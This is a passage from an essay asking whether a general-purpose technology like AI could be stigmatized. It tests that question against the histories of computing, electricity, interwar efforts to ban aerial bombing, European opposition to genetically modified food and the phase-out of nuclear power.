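In the preamble to the Privacy Act of 1974, Congress said that computers had greatly magnified the harm to privacy, but also called them "essential to the efficient operations of the Government". The Act's rules cover paper files as well as tapes, so Congress defined the wrong by what officials do with records, whether or not they use a computer. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT and one of the harshest critics inside the profession, drew a similar line. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he called some projects obscene, including any that put a computer where a person needs respect, understanding and love, but he continued to teach computer science.

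### Why no general stigma lasted

Computing had no single harm that could stand for all the others. Its critics complained of surveillance, the war, impersonal bureaucracy and lost jobs, and someone worried about his credit record had no particular reason to care about military uses of computers. Electricity did have such a harm in electrocution, a new way of dying with a newly coined name, yet it still escaped stigma. The variety of harms therefore helps to explain why computing escaped stigma but does little to explain why electricity did.

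A clear boundary can make a technology easier to oppose, but it does not ensure that the opposition succeeds. Anyone who condemned "the computer" had to decide what to think about its use in payrolls, airline bookings and hospital laboratories. A national data centre was easier to identify, and Congress did stop it, but the linked computers Baran had described later did much of the same work without a national centre. Alternating current was at least as easy to identify, and it was widely adopted despite opposition.

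The distribution of benefits mattered in both cases. Nearly everyone stood to gain from cheap light, while most of those killed, as Edison acknowledged, were employees of lighting and telegraph companies. Gas has no comparable group of satisfied users.

It would be hard to find a critic who was not also a user. Edison sold electricity, Ware and Baran designed computer systems, and students needed time on the machines they picketed. Stigma requires people to separate "us" from "them", which is awkward for critics who do the same thing as the people they accuse. Such critics tend to distinguish good practice from bad, which leads to codes and statutes. The critics' own use is probably the most important of the four reasons, though the example of smokers shows that it does not rule out stigma.

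### A pledge to do without industry

Scharre and Lamberth make the best-known argument that nobody could renounce AI as a whole, comparing such a pledge to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". In a later article, they add that it is unclear whether governments could even have drawn a line between civilian and military industry. From 1868 to 1936, governments instead regulated particular products such as exploding bullets, gas, submarines and warships. None of those treaties tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Several failed because their rules did not suit the fighting, not because states could not define the weapons. For example, a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship, as the law required, was vulnerable even to a lightly armed one.

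This is convincing as a claim about treaties but less convincing as a claim about stigma, because a person can condemn what no government could ban. In *Hind Swaraj* (1909), Gandhi called machinery a great sin. When challenged about the printing press that would spread his own book, he answered that people sometimes use poison to kill poison. So even someone who uses the products of industry can condemn industry as a whole. But independent India built steel mills, and the stigma that Gandhi's movement did create attached to something much smaller, foreign cloth, which his followers burned in public.

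The comparison also leaves out targets narrower than a whole technology but broader than a single weapon, such as alternating current and the national data centre. AI has similar targets, such as the specialised chips that Lamberth and Scharre would consider controlling. It would be absurd to give up industry as a whole, but that doesn't show whether stigma could attach to these narrower targets.

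### Whether technologies are neutral

Some writers reject the comparison with electricity because it makes AI sound innocent. Bächle and Bareis, in *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, hold that no technology is neutral and that digital, networked and AI-enabled ones have a particular potential for violence. One of their reasons is universality, because people can use these systems for purposes that nobody predicted, and armies have long done so. Another is autonomy, which lets armies divide violence into automated steps of identifying, tracking and engaging an enemy, with no human involved. They concede that the same technologies may serve medicine, research and education. If they are right, AI as a whole might deserve the condemnation that Premise 2 says it cannot receive.

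The argument from universality holds that AI is inherently violent because it is open to unforeseen uses. Electricity was open in the same way, and people used it both to aim guns and to light operating theatres. If this openness makes a technology inherently violent, it also makes it inherently medical. Autonomy is a better reason to call AI inherently violent, but it applies only to systems that track or attack people, and most AI, such as a program that translates letters, does neither.

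The equipment itself matters too, contrary to the old military view of nuclear weapons that only the user's intentions do. A 2,000-volt line above a street is more dangerous than a 110-volt main, whoever owns it and however good the owner's motives. The engineers and insurers of 1897 took that for granted and wrote their rules about the equipment.

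## Aviation

Governments spent about forty years trying to limit what armies could drop from the air, though none ever proposed to keep electricity out of war. They began before the aeroplane existed, and over the years they considered a ban on all bombing, limits on targets, the abolition of bombers and even international ownership of airlines.

### From balloons to the draft rules of 1923

In July 1899, four years before the Wright brothers flew, the International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,1)* prohibited dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature". It made no exception for military targets. But it lasted five years, applied only to wars between its parties, and stopped applying if a non-party joined the war.

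The declaration had expired by the time delegates returned to The Hague in 1907, and they renewed it until the close of a third peace conference, which never met. *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910) lists Britain and the United States among the signatories, but not France, Germany, Italy, Japan or Russia. Aircraft had begun to look useful, and most of the powers likely to use them did not sign. When an Italian airman dropped bombs near Tripoli in 1911, the declaration did not bind Italy.

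Scharre and Lamberth write that Germany bombed Belgium and Britain from airships despite the Hague prohibitions, but by 1914 the balloon declaration did not bind Germany. Only a separate 1907 rule against bombarding undefended towns remained. Scharre and Lamberth count 51 German airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, which together killed about 1,400 people. Londoners called the airships "baby-killers", condemning the machine as well as what its crew did.

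In the winter of 1922–23, jurists from six countries met at The Hague to try again to regulate bombing. Protecting "undefended" towns made little sense by then, because hardly any town could defend itself against aircraft, so the jurists based their rules on the target instead. Their *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War and Air Warfare* (1923) forbade bombing meant to terrorize civilians and allowed bombing only of military objectives, such as troops, depots, important arms factories and railways that armies used. Airmen could not bomb even these targets if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. Close to the fighting on the ground, however, they could bomb a town if they had reason to think that the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians.

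No government ratified these rules, but *Air bombardment regulation* (1934), written for the U.S. Naval Institute, still judged them the best anyone had produced. They also allowed a country at war to turn its civil aircraft into military ones, but only on its own territory. Governments worried about such conversions more than almost anything else in the next round of negotiations.

### Airliners as bombers

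Many people in Britain between the wars expected the next war to open with a "knock-out blow", in which fleets of bombers would wreck cities and lead civilians to force their government to surrender within days or weeks. In *World police for world peace*, Holman (2009) traces the popularity of this idea to articles that P.R.C. Groves, a retired air officer, wrote for *The Times* in 1922. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through", which became the slogan for this idea. In the same speech he spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing the world's air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

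Baldwin mentioned civil aviation because airliners could be converted into bombers. Groves had argued that any aeroplane able to carry passengers a given distance could carry the same weight of bombs just as far. Early airliners were often surplus bombers. According to Holman's history blog Airminded (2006), this frightened people because they believed that nothing could stop bombers, and that a country with many airliners might add hundreds of bombers to its air force in days. They worried most about Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden any military aircraft, but whose airliners flew more than three times as far as Britain's in 1928. If every country scrapped its bombers, the country with the biggest airlines might dominate the rest.

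At the world disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932, France proposed internationalising civil aviation and creating an international police force. According to the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), only international unions could own transport aircraft above a certain size, and the League could requisition these aircraft at any time. Countries would keep their own small civil aircraft. The French may not have been sincere, since *France and the World Disarmament Conference* cites archival evidence that the planners did not mean to disarm at all.

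In May, the conference's Air Commission tried to decide which aircraft were offensive weapons. Germany proposed classing all military aviation as offensive and abolishing or internationalising it, but lost by 22 votes to seven (Wanganui Chronicle, *Air Armaments*, 1932). The commission then concluded that every kind of air armament could be used in an attack to some extent.

On 23 July the conference resolved to prohibit air attacks on civilians absolutely. It also resolved to abolish all bombing between the parties if they could agree on how to enforce this, including rules for civil aircraft. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga (1932), in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*, warned that a ban on attacking civilians would remain "purely theoretical" unless states also limited bombing to military objectives or abolished it. He wanted the conference to take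 up abolition first.

Abolishing air armaments depended on controlling civil aviation, and states could not agree to do that. In February 1933 the British minister Anthony Eden argued that abolition was impossible without international control of civil aviation. The American delegate replied that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable, according to the Press Association's *Regulation of Aviation*. Britain's own draft treaty, presented that March, banned bombing except "for police purposes" in outlying regions, by which it meant places such as Iraq, where the Royal Air Force bombed rebellious villages. The ban passed its first reading in May, but the exception drew strong objections. One sarcastic question, in the press report *To Abolish Bombing*, was why remote regions should enjoy these fruits of civilisation when people closer to a capital did not. In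 June a British member of parliament defended the exception, calling aircraft the "sole economical means" of meeting Britain's treaty obligations in certain territories (Hansard 1933). Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the conference's main commission last met in June 1934. A year later Eden told parliament that he saw no use in pressing the plan.

The British exception is the best evidence in this history for Premise 3, that nobody condemns what armies depend on, and it is weaker than it first appears. Britain would not give up cheap colonial bombing because it depended on it, but other delegates, including China's Wellington Koo, still condemned the practice.

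The fear that airliners would be converted into bombers proved largely unfounded. Airlines want aircraft that are cheap to run, while air forces want speed, and by the late 1930s airliners were so slow that fighters would have shot them down easily. Holman (2013), in *The shadow of the airliner*, calls the converted airliner a mirage that still influenced the debate. Perhaps the only airliners that ever served as bombers were a few German Zeppelins, one of which raided Antwerp in September 1914. The fear was understandable, though. As late as June 1935, The Spectator (1935) held that a good bomber needed precisely the same qualities as a good transport aircraft.

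The overlap between airliners and bombers was a bigger problem for a treaty than it would have been for a stigma. A treaty has to prevent governments from secretly preparing to cheat, so the negotiators had to consider every large aircraft. People who merely condemn bombers can wait to condemn an airliner until a government fits it with bomb racks. Many people evidently could easily tell the two apart. In the Peace Ballot of 1934–35, an unofficial British referendum, about 9.6 million people voted for the total abolition of military aircraft, according to *Spectre and spectacle* (2023).

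They did not have to dislike flying, either. The Labour politician Philip Noel Baker wanted the League to run its own air police, with a thousand fighters and no bombers, at a fifth of what Europe was spending on national air forces. He reasoned that once states had disbanded those forces, the police would face nothing worse than converted airliners. Jonathan Griffin, a writer on air policy, proposed a single company, World Airways, that would own every civil aircraft in the world and sell its shares through post offices. *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021) argues that such schemes reflected a national enthusiasm for aviation as well as fear of bombing. This counts against Premise 2, that a general-purpose technology offers no object for stigma, because the public was ready to reject one large class of aircraft while admiring the rest. But a vote for abolition is not a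 stigma, and hardly anyone treated airmen as disgraced.

### How the limits on targets gave way

By 1938 only limits on targets were still under discussion. That September, as Scharre and Lamberth recount, the League of Nations unanimously resolved that intentional bombing of civilians was illegal, that airmen must aim at identifiable military objectives, and that they must not negligently hit civilians nearby. The Spectator's *The Bombing of Civilians* argued that the proposals had little practical interest, since such an agreement would work only if it was practicable and governments trusted one another to observe it.

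When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked every government involved to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, as long as its enemies did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed, but Germany then bombed Poland heavily. It argued that the Hague rules protected only undefended cities and that Warsaw had defences. Poland had little means of retaliating and made only one air attack on Germany, against a factory.

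Germany was far more careful with Britain, which could retaliate. Hitler initially forbade air attacks even on British warships unless Britain attacked first. Britain bombed German ships but avoided targets on land, where it would have killed civilians. Then in May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing about a thousand people, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain responded by extending its raids to oil plants, railways and factories in Germany. British crews had orders to hit military targets, but their aim was so poor that in practice they bombed cities indiscriminately. Germany made small raids on British industry and airfields in return, and Hitler reserved for himself the decision to order "terror attacks" as a reprisal.

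On the night of 24 August several German bombers lost their way and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in retaliation. Hitler publicly vowed to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz followed. By the end of the war, the Royal Air Force estimated, bombing had destroyed at least 40 per cent of each of more than twenty German cities.

Until that August, each government could claim that it was still keeping its promise, Germany by relying on the word "undefended" and Britain on the phrase "military target". Scharre and Lamberth argue that restraint collapsed because of accident, miscalculation and anger, even though both sides reviled terror bombing and wanted mutual restraint. If they are right, stigma against a use of a technology can do very little to prevent that use, at least when each side thinks it is only retaliating.

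Much of the 1923 law returned after the war. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed new limits in its *Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1956), and in 1977 states adopted the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The protocol forbids attacks on civilians and violence mainly intended to terrorize them. It also forbids treating a city as a single target because it contains several separate military objectives, which is roughly what the bomber fleets of the 1940s did. Attacks on military targets remain lawful unless the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The United States has never ratified the protocol.

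The condemnation of bombing cities also survived, and governments now rarely admit to doing it on purpose. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Military leaders first defended the strike and then apologised for it as a mistake, but did not apologise for having drones. Killing civilians by accident in an attack on a military target brings much less disgrace than killing them deliberately, and Scharre and Lamberth think wartime bombing made such accidental deaths seem normal.

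### Whether a complete ban would have held

Bombing a city to terrorize its people is a disgrace, but nobody is ashamed to board an airliner, and air forces recruit with pride. This does not prove that people can stigmatize only the uses of a general-purpose technology. Campaigners in the 1930s targeted the bomber itself or the whole military air force, and they could identify that target without much difficulty. They lost because Britain wanted to bomb its colonies, the United States would not submit its airlines to international control, and Germany was rearming. Nobody can know whether a stigma on bombers would have formed if states had abolished them in 1933 and left them unused for a decade or two, as they did with gas.

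Scharre and Lamberth suggest instead that restraint might have succeeded if states had tried to ban military aircraft entirely, because they find that complete bans hold better in wartime than partial ones. Their best evidence is that the same governments, in the same war, kept the rule against using gas but gave up their limits on bombing. Schelling's argument about simple rules explains the difference fairly well. Using any gas at all was an obvious escalation that leaders could prevent by keeping the stocks locked up, whereas a lost bomber crew could break the rule against bombing cities by accident.

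States tried to agree on a ban at Geneva and failed, which is a serious difficulty for the suggestion. If governments mostly ban outright what they can do without, the simplicity of the rule may get undeserved credit. Aircraft were much harder to do without than gas. They sank ships, scouted and supported advancing troops, and Germany's rapid conquests of 1939 and 1940 depended on them.

The Hague declaration of 1899 supports this objection. It was the nearest thing to a complete ban on bombing that states ever put into force. Several of the strongest powers declined to renew it once aircraft improved, so nobody had to break it. The Treaty of Versailles went further by banning German military aircraft altogether, and Germany evaded the ban in secret before openly announcing its new air force in 1935. But the victors had imposed that ban while keeping their own aircraft, so it was not sustained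 by reciprocity.

Scharre and Lamberth are more convincing about governments that already want restraint. Britain's early policy of bombing ships but nothing on land was fairly clear, and it more or less held for eight months. The vaguer rule that replaced it, which allowed military targets on land, lasted little more than three. The comparison is rough because the war in the west was quiet for most of those eight months. Still, it suggests that a limit on one use of a technology can be simple enough to keep even if it doesn't cover the whole technology, and that "military targets only" was not simple enough for the bombers of 1940.

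## Genetically modified crops

In the late 1990s many Europeans turned against food from plants whose DNA scientists had altered in a laboratory. People in the 1930s could hate bombers and admire airliners because the two were different machines, but a genetically modified tomato looks like any other tomato, and growers want roughly the same things from it. These critics objected to how the food was made. If that objection amounted to a stigma, then people can condemn a technique as well as the uses of a technology.

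### How a technology becomes tainted

The idea that a technology can carry a stigma comes from research on how people judge risk. *Technological Stigma* (1995), by Robin Gregory, James Flynn and Paul Slovic, describes the conditions that favour it. People dread the hazard, have not chosen to be exposed to it, and see it as violating a standard of what is right or natural. Its harms fall on some groups more than others, nobody can say how bad the worst outcome would be, and the people in charge seem incompetent or compromised. *The Affect Heuristic* (2001), a later chapter on the theory, stresses the violation of a standard. A stigmatized thing was good, or should have been, and now seems spoiled. Food can fit that description more easily than most things.

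Few people experience such a hazard themselves, so they learn about it from others. The geographer Roger Kasperson and his colleagues used the term "social amplification of risk" for the way people and groups strengthen or weaken a warning as they pass it on, with effects that can spread far beyond the original event (restated in Kasperson, 2012, *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*).

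*Coping with Stigma* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997) gives an example from Oxnard, California, one of the proposed sites for a natural gas terminal in the 1970s. Opponents had maps showing where a cloud of exploding gas might drift in different winds, and every resident could find their house under the cloud on at least one map. The maps gave no probabilities. Federal regulators put the odds of one of the worst cases, with 130,000 deaths, at one in a number more than fifty digits long. The state legislature rewrote the siting rules anyway, and Oxnard no longer qualified.

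How much an accident alarms people also depends on what they think it means. A train crash can kill many people without making people doubt the safety of trains. Kunreuther and Slovic expected that even a small accident at a recombinant-DNA laboratory, where scientists splice genes from one organism into another, could have immense social consequences, because people would see it as a sign of worse to come.

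The theory's main evidence is avoidance, such as falling sales and house prices, but people also avoid things they merely fear. To tell whether people saw modified food as disgraceful as well as frightening, we have to look at how they treated the companies that made and sold it.

### How modified food lost its reputation

In February 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling paste from tomatoes that the company Zeneca had genetically modified to soften more slowly. The paste was labeled as genetically modified and cost less by weight than ordinary paste. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans by 1999. Genetic modification evidently didn't repel them at first, or not enough to outweigh the lower price.

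A month after the paste went on sale, the British government announced that beef from cattle with the brain disease BSE had probably given several young people a fatal illness. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, but the public had already begun to doubt them. Kunreuther and Slovic (1999) report that after press stories in the autumn of 1995, beef consumption fell 20 per cent by Christmas and some 1.4 million households stopped buying it. They add that trust forms slowly and that one mishap can destroy it. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but shoppers now had to take the word of the same officials about modified food.

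That autumn the first large American harvest of modified soya reached European ports, already mixed with ordinary soya. Monsanto had altered the plants to survive its own weedkiller. Many processed foods contain soya, so shoppers could not easily avoid it. The benefits went to farmers and Monsanto. The crop now met nearly every condition for stigma that Gregory, Flynn and Slovic had listed.

Opponents of modified food could appeal to an existing preference. Americans and Europeans already favoured natural things before such food appeared, according to a review summarised in Neuroscience News' *Confronting 'Yucky' Attitudes About Genetically Engineered Foods*. Paul Lewis, an English professor, coined the word "Frankenfood" in a 1992 letter to *The New York Times*, and according to Nagy and colleagues (2018) it became the symbol for modified crops. In June 1998 Prince Charles wrote in the *Daily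 Telegraph* that genetic modification took mankind into realms that belonged to God. Two months later Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at a Scottish research institute, said on television that modified potatoes had stunted his rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. His institute suspended him, and the Royal Society later found the work flawed. But in February 1999 a group of scientists defended him, and several British newspapers campaigned against modified food for weeks.

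Retailers then moved quickly. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, had already promised in 1998 to remove modified ingredients from its own brands. In March 1999 Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer joined chains from France, Belgium, Switzerland, Italy and Ireland in seeking unmodified supplies. Tesco, Unilever and Nestlé's British branch followed within weeks, and the tomato paste disappeared from the shelves that year. In December the press reported that the caterer at Monsanto's British headquarters had stopped serving modified soya and maize.

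Supermarkets' decisions to stop selling genetically modified food are better evidence of stigma than falling sales would be, because managers did not need to think the food was dangerous. They only needed to fear being the last chain to sell it. Countries signed the landmine treaty for much the same reason, and both cases fit Allison's account of stigma, which does not require sincere disapproval.

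Labels helped to spread the disapproval, though not by themselves. The wording that had done the tomato paste no harm in 1996 had become a warning by 1999, and when the European Union (EU) began to require labels on food from modified soya and maize, many manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid them. An experiment in an American grocery store suggests that people's reactions also depend on what they expect of a food. The American Marketing Association's *Why Consumers Don't See the Benefit of Genetically Modified Foods* (2018) reports that 45 per cent of shoppers would try a modified plum if they saw its packaging before they learned that it was modified, but only 27 per cent would if they saw the packaging afterwards. The researchers think that the packaging led shoppers to see the plum as man-made, so learning that it was modified put them off less.

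### A law about method

European law singled out genetic modification before the public did. A 1990 directive, adopted before any modified crop was on sale in Europe, covered organisms whose genetic material had been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". It exempted plants bred by treating seeds with radiation or chemicals, which changes their DNA at random. Golden Promise, a barley long popular with whisky distillers, came from seed that scientists had exposed to gamma rays, but nobody campaigned against the whisky made from it.

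In 1986 the United States government decided to regulate the products of biotechnology under existing laws and to give little weight to how they were made. In principle, American regulators judge a new maize mainly by whether it is safe to eat and plant.

From 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new modified crops, because several governments refused to approve more without stricter rules. Rules adopted in 2003 require a label on food that contains modified organisms or comes from them, unless the traces are accidental and make up no more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient. Oil from modified soya needs the label even when refining has removed all the altered DNA, so the label shows where a food came from but not necessarily what it contains. Since 2015 EU governments have been free to ban the cultivation of a modified crop without claiming that it is dangerous, and more than half of them soon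 did so for all or part of their territory.

This order of events matters for Premise 1, that stigma needs an object people can pick out. Shoppers cannot see or taste the difference between a genetically modified plant and an irradiated one, and many biologists think it has little bearing on safety. Modified crops were distinct enough to condemn partly because a statute defined them, laboratories could test for them, and labels identified them in shops.

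### Whether the opposition is absolute

Someone who condemns a technique in itself should still condemn it when it is safe and useful. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) tested whether Americans object to genetic modification in this way. In 2013 they surveyed people who matched the American population in age, gender and income, and kept the 859 who passed two attention checks. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals, including that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers excluded 56 people whose answers contradicted each other. Of the remaining 803, 515 (64 per cent) were opponents, and 366 of the opponents (71 per cent) agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the benefits and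 risks.

The participants also read short descriptions of people eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolute opponents averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Once the analysis controlled for disgust, anger did not distinguish absolute opponents from other opponents. In a pilot study, 355 online workers rated ten arguments in favour of modified food, including that it could prevent blindness among the poor. Absolute opponents made up 35 per cent of those who gave their own view before reading the arguments and 29 per cent of those who gave it afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

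Opposition in Europe looks stronger still. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) asked 1,599 people in three countries similar questions, and 93 per cent of French opponents and 87 per cent of German opponents took the absolute position. According to slides from the same team's talk *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (2019), absolute opponents made up 85 per cent of all French participants, 73 per cent of Germans and 53 per cent of Americans.

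Other psychologists dispute what these answers mean. Gray and Schein (2016) argue in *No Absolutism Here* that the absolutism is hypothetical and that perceived harm predicts people's judgments far better than disgust. Royzman, Cusimano and colleagues (2019) argue in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* that lay people oppose modified food because they think it is unsafe and of doubtful value, and that this explanation also shows how to ease their opposition. In earlier work, the same critics found that people who think about modified food mostly feel worry and suspicion, and hardly ever disgust in the strict sense.

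The 2016 survey gives the critics some support. Perceived risk predicted support for legal restrictions much more strongly than disgust did, with standardised coefficients of 0.55 and 0.12. Scott and colleagues answer that risk judgments may come from disgust, especially when people know little about the subject. In another 2013 survey, 54 per cent of Americans said they knew very little or nothing about biotechnology. Both sides accept the correlation but disagree about the direction of causation, which a single survey can't settle.

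Another result casts doubt on the word "absolute". For comparison, Scott and colleagues asked the same questions about fishing that kills dolphins, and 72 per cent of participants counted as absolute opponents. Taken literally, their answers mean that they would forbid such fishing even if it were the only way to prevent a famine. Most of them probably meant that they were strongly against it, and many opponents of modified food may have meant the same.

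A stigma does not have to be absolute, however. People who look down on smoking would presumably make an exception if cigarettes cured cancer. The more important question is whether Royzman and colleagues are right that the hostility is a judgment about safety and value, which would make it fear or simple dislike rather than stigma. I don't think that explanation fully fits the European record. It does not account well for companies that kept defending the safety of modified food while hurrying to get rid of it, or for the plum, which was equally safe with and without its packaging. The 2019 talk also reported that opposition responds specifically to arguments that answer the moral objection. Fear probably explains much of the hostility in Europe, with stigma adding to it.

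### Insulin, cheese and animal feed

In 1982 British and American regulators approved insulin made by bacteria that carried the human gene for it. In most rich countries it replaced the pig and cattle insulin that people with diabetes had been injecting, and few patients seem to have felt ashamed of using it. In European opinion surveys of the late 1990s, support for genetically modified food was falling, while most people still approved of using the same methods to make medicines.

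Genetic modification sometimes met resistance in medicine too. In the mid-1980s the German company Hoechst applied to make insulin with modified bacteria in Frankfurt. Local opponents and the Greens resisted, and in 1989 a court stopped the project because Germany had no law on gene technology. Production began only in 1998, and in the meantime German patients injected insulin made abroad with modified organisms. Opponents objected to the technique, and that objection faded in medicine just as it was growing stronger in food.

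Stigma did not attach to every food made with genetic modification. Most hard cheese now contains an enzyme from modified microbes, which replaced an extract from calves' stomachs, and some vegetarians welcomed the change. EU rules do not require a label on this cheese, or on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate modified feed. Europe imports millions of tonnes of modified soya a year for its livestock. Modified cotton is also used in shirts without public comment.

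Opponents of genetically modified crops objected to the technique, whatever the crops were for. Campaigners fought both weedkiller-resistant soya and golden rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A to poor children. In April 2024 a Philippine court halted the cultivation of golden rice after a petition by Greenpeace and others. No comparable campaign followed when breeders raised the vitamin A content of maize and sweet potatoes by conventional means. People did not condemn genetic modification in most other fields, so a defender of the argument is partly right to say that they condemned only its use in food. But food is a very wide use, and the stigma attached to one technique within it. The argument allows only for stigma against a whole technology or a narrow use, so it does not cover this case.

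Medicine may have avoided this stigma for several reasons. Diabetics benefit directly from insulin, and people don't expect drugs to be natural. The modified bacteria that make insulin are also kept in sealed tanks, so they can't spread their genes to neighbouring fields as crops can. A medical purpose doesn't always prevent stigma, though, and in 2018 scientists around the world condemned the Chinese researcher who announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

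This evidence fits fairly well with Premise 3, that nobody condemns what civilians and armies depend on. Europeans rejected modified food when they hardly relied on it and could buy unmodified soya from Brazil at a modest extra cost. Where replacement would have been expensive, as with animal feed, the rules let them use modified crops without having to notice. In the United States, about nine tenths of maize and soya was modified by 2013, yet most people in the survey were against it, which seems to contradict the premise. But Scott and colleagues point out that many opponents were probably eating it without knowing, and people can easily condemn something they don't know they depend on.

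### How general the technology is

The case bears on Premise 2, that a general-purpose technology offers no object for stigma, only if genetic modification is general-purpose. It clearly has two of the three marks Bresnahan and Trajtenberg listed. Scientists have kept improving it, from the first spliced bacteria of 1973 to the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and it has led to further inventions in drugs, vaccines, crops and detergents. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list biotechnology among two dozen general-purpose technologies in *Economic Transformations* (2005).

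The breadth of genetic engineering is more doubtful. Farms, drug companies and chemical plants use it, but banks, builders and railways mostly do not, and households can't use it directly. It is a broad technology, but not a general-purpose one by the standard of electricity or computing. A defender of Premise 2 could fairly say that modified crops show only what can happen to a technology with a few large, separate branches. But the condemned branch covered every plant that people eat and every trait that a breeder might want, which is much wider than a single application.

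### Gene editing and the new European rules

CRISPR lets breeders make small changes at a chosen place in a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. Some of these changes could also happen by chance in a field. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice nevertheless ruled that the law on genetically modified organisms covers gene-edited plants, even those with a single precise edit. It held that the law exempts only methods with a long safety record, which include older methods that cause thousands of random mutations.

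The European Commission proposed a separate regime in July 2023 for plants made with what it called new genomic techniques. Parliament backed the idea in February 2024 by 307 votes to 263 but wanted labels on all the resulting products. In December 2025 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on a text, which still needed formal votes. The text would treat an edited plant much like a conventional one if nature or ordinary breeding could have produced the same changes. Labels would be required on bags of seed but not on food in shops. Other edited plants would stay under the older law on genetically modified organisms. England had already adopted similar rules for "precision bred" plants, which took effect in November 2025.

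Public worry seems to have eased over the same period. In a 2010 European survey, 66 per cent of people said modified food worried them. In the European Food Safety Authority's 2019 survey, 27 per cent picked modified ingredients as one of the food issues that concerned them most. The 2019 question covered only people's main concerns, so the true decline is probably smaller than it looks.

The agreement is weaker evidence that the stigma has faded than it first appears. It does nothing for older modified crops, which contain genes from other species. Edited plants qualify for lighter rules only if they could have arisen naturally, the same standard by which people first objected to modified food. The negotiators also kept edited plants out of organic farming and denied the lighter rules to plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce known insecticides, however small the edit. With that last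 exclusion, a law that originally sorted crops by method now sorts some by purpose as well.

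## Useful technologies that were stigmatized or given up

Europeans gave up little by refusing modified soya, so Premise 3, that nobody condemns what civilians and armies depend on, needs harder tests. The strong form of the premise is that nobody ever shuns a useful technology. The weak form is that stigma fails where no substitute exists, so people may still shun a useful technology if they can replace it. "Fails" could mean that the stigma never forms, or that it forms but doesn't make anyone stop using the technology.

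### Nuclear power

Most people first heard of nuclear fission when it destroyed Hiroshima. A reactor splits the same kinds of atoms slowly to boil water, and in 1953 President Eisenhower began a campaign, "Atoms for Peace", to improve fission's reputation. The association with the bomb was hard to break because it was partly justified. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But the stigma also spread to technology unrelated to bombs. In the 1980s hospitals dropped the word "nuclear" from nuclear magnetic resonance imaging, now MRI, partly because it alarmed patients.

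Much of the hostility to nuclear reactors is fear of accidents, which would not count as stigma, but the fear is out of proportion to the danger. Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), cites estimates that coal kills about 25 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year, while nuclear power kills 0.03. He attributes the excess fear to nuclear power's association with weapons and an exaggerated dread of radioactivity. There are also signs that nuclear power is seen as disgraceful. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) records that divestment campaigners, who press investors to sell their holdings in firms they consider immoral, have targeted nuclear utilities as well as tobacco, gambling and pornography.

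Germany gave up nuclear reactors that it was using heavily. Protests began in the 1970s at Wyhl, where a reactor was planned, and later fed into the Green Party. Germany started building no new reactors after 1982, but in 2010 existing ones still generated more than a fifth of the country's electricity. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to close them all, and the last three shut down in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly data from power plants to estimate that coal plants and imports replaced most of the power lost to the closures after 2011, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly through deaths from air pollution. Heninger, drawing on the same research, puts the additional deaths at about 1,100 a year, while the Japanese government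 has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima.

This is enough to refute the strong form of Premise 3, but the evidence fits the weak form better. Italy had been getting less than 5 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power before it voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident. Germany had alternatives in coal, imports and Russian gas. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, and its anti-nuclear movement has achieved much less. But the French government announced its reactor programme after the 1973 oil crisis without public or parliamentary debate, so the country became dependent on nuclear power before opponents had much chance to stop it.

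Opponents can also keep people from coming to depend on a technology. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes part of the high price of nuclear power to public hostility and tighter rules, which led companies to build fewer plants and so gave engineers fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. A manager who rejects a reactor today may be thinking only of its price, but hostility helped to raise that price. Similarly, the bad reputation of gas weapons may have kept armies from learning to use them well.

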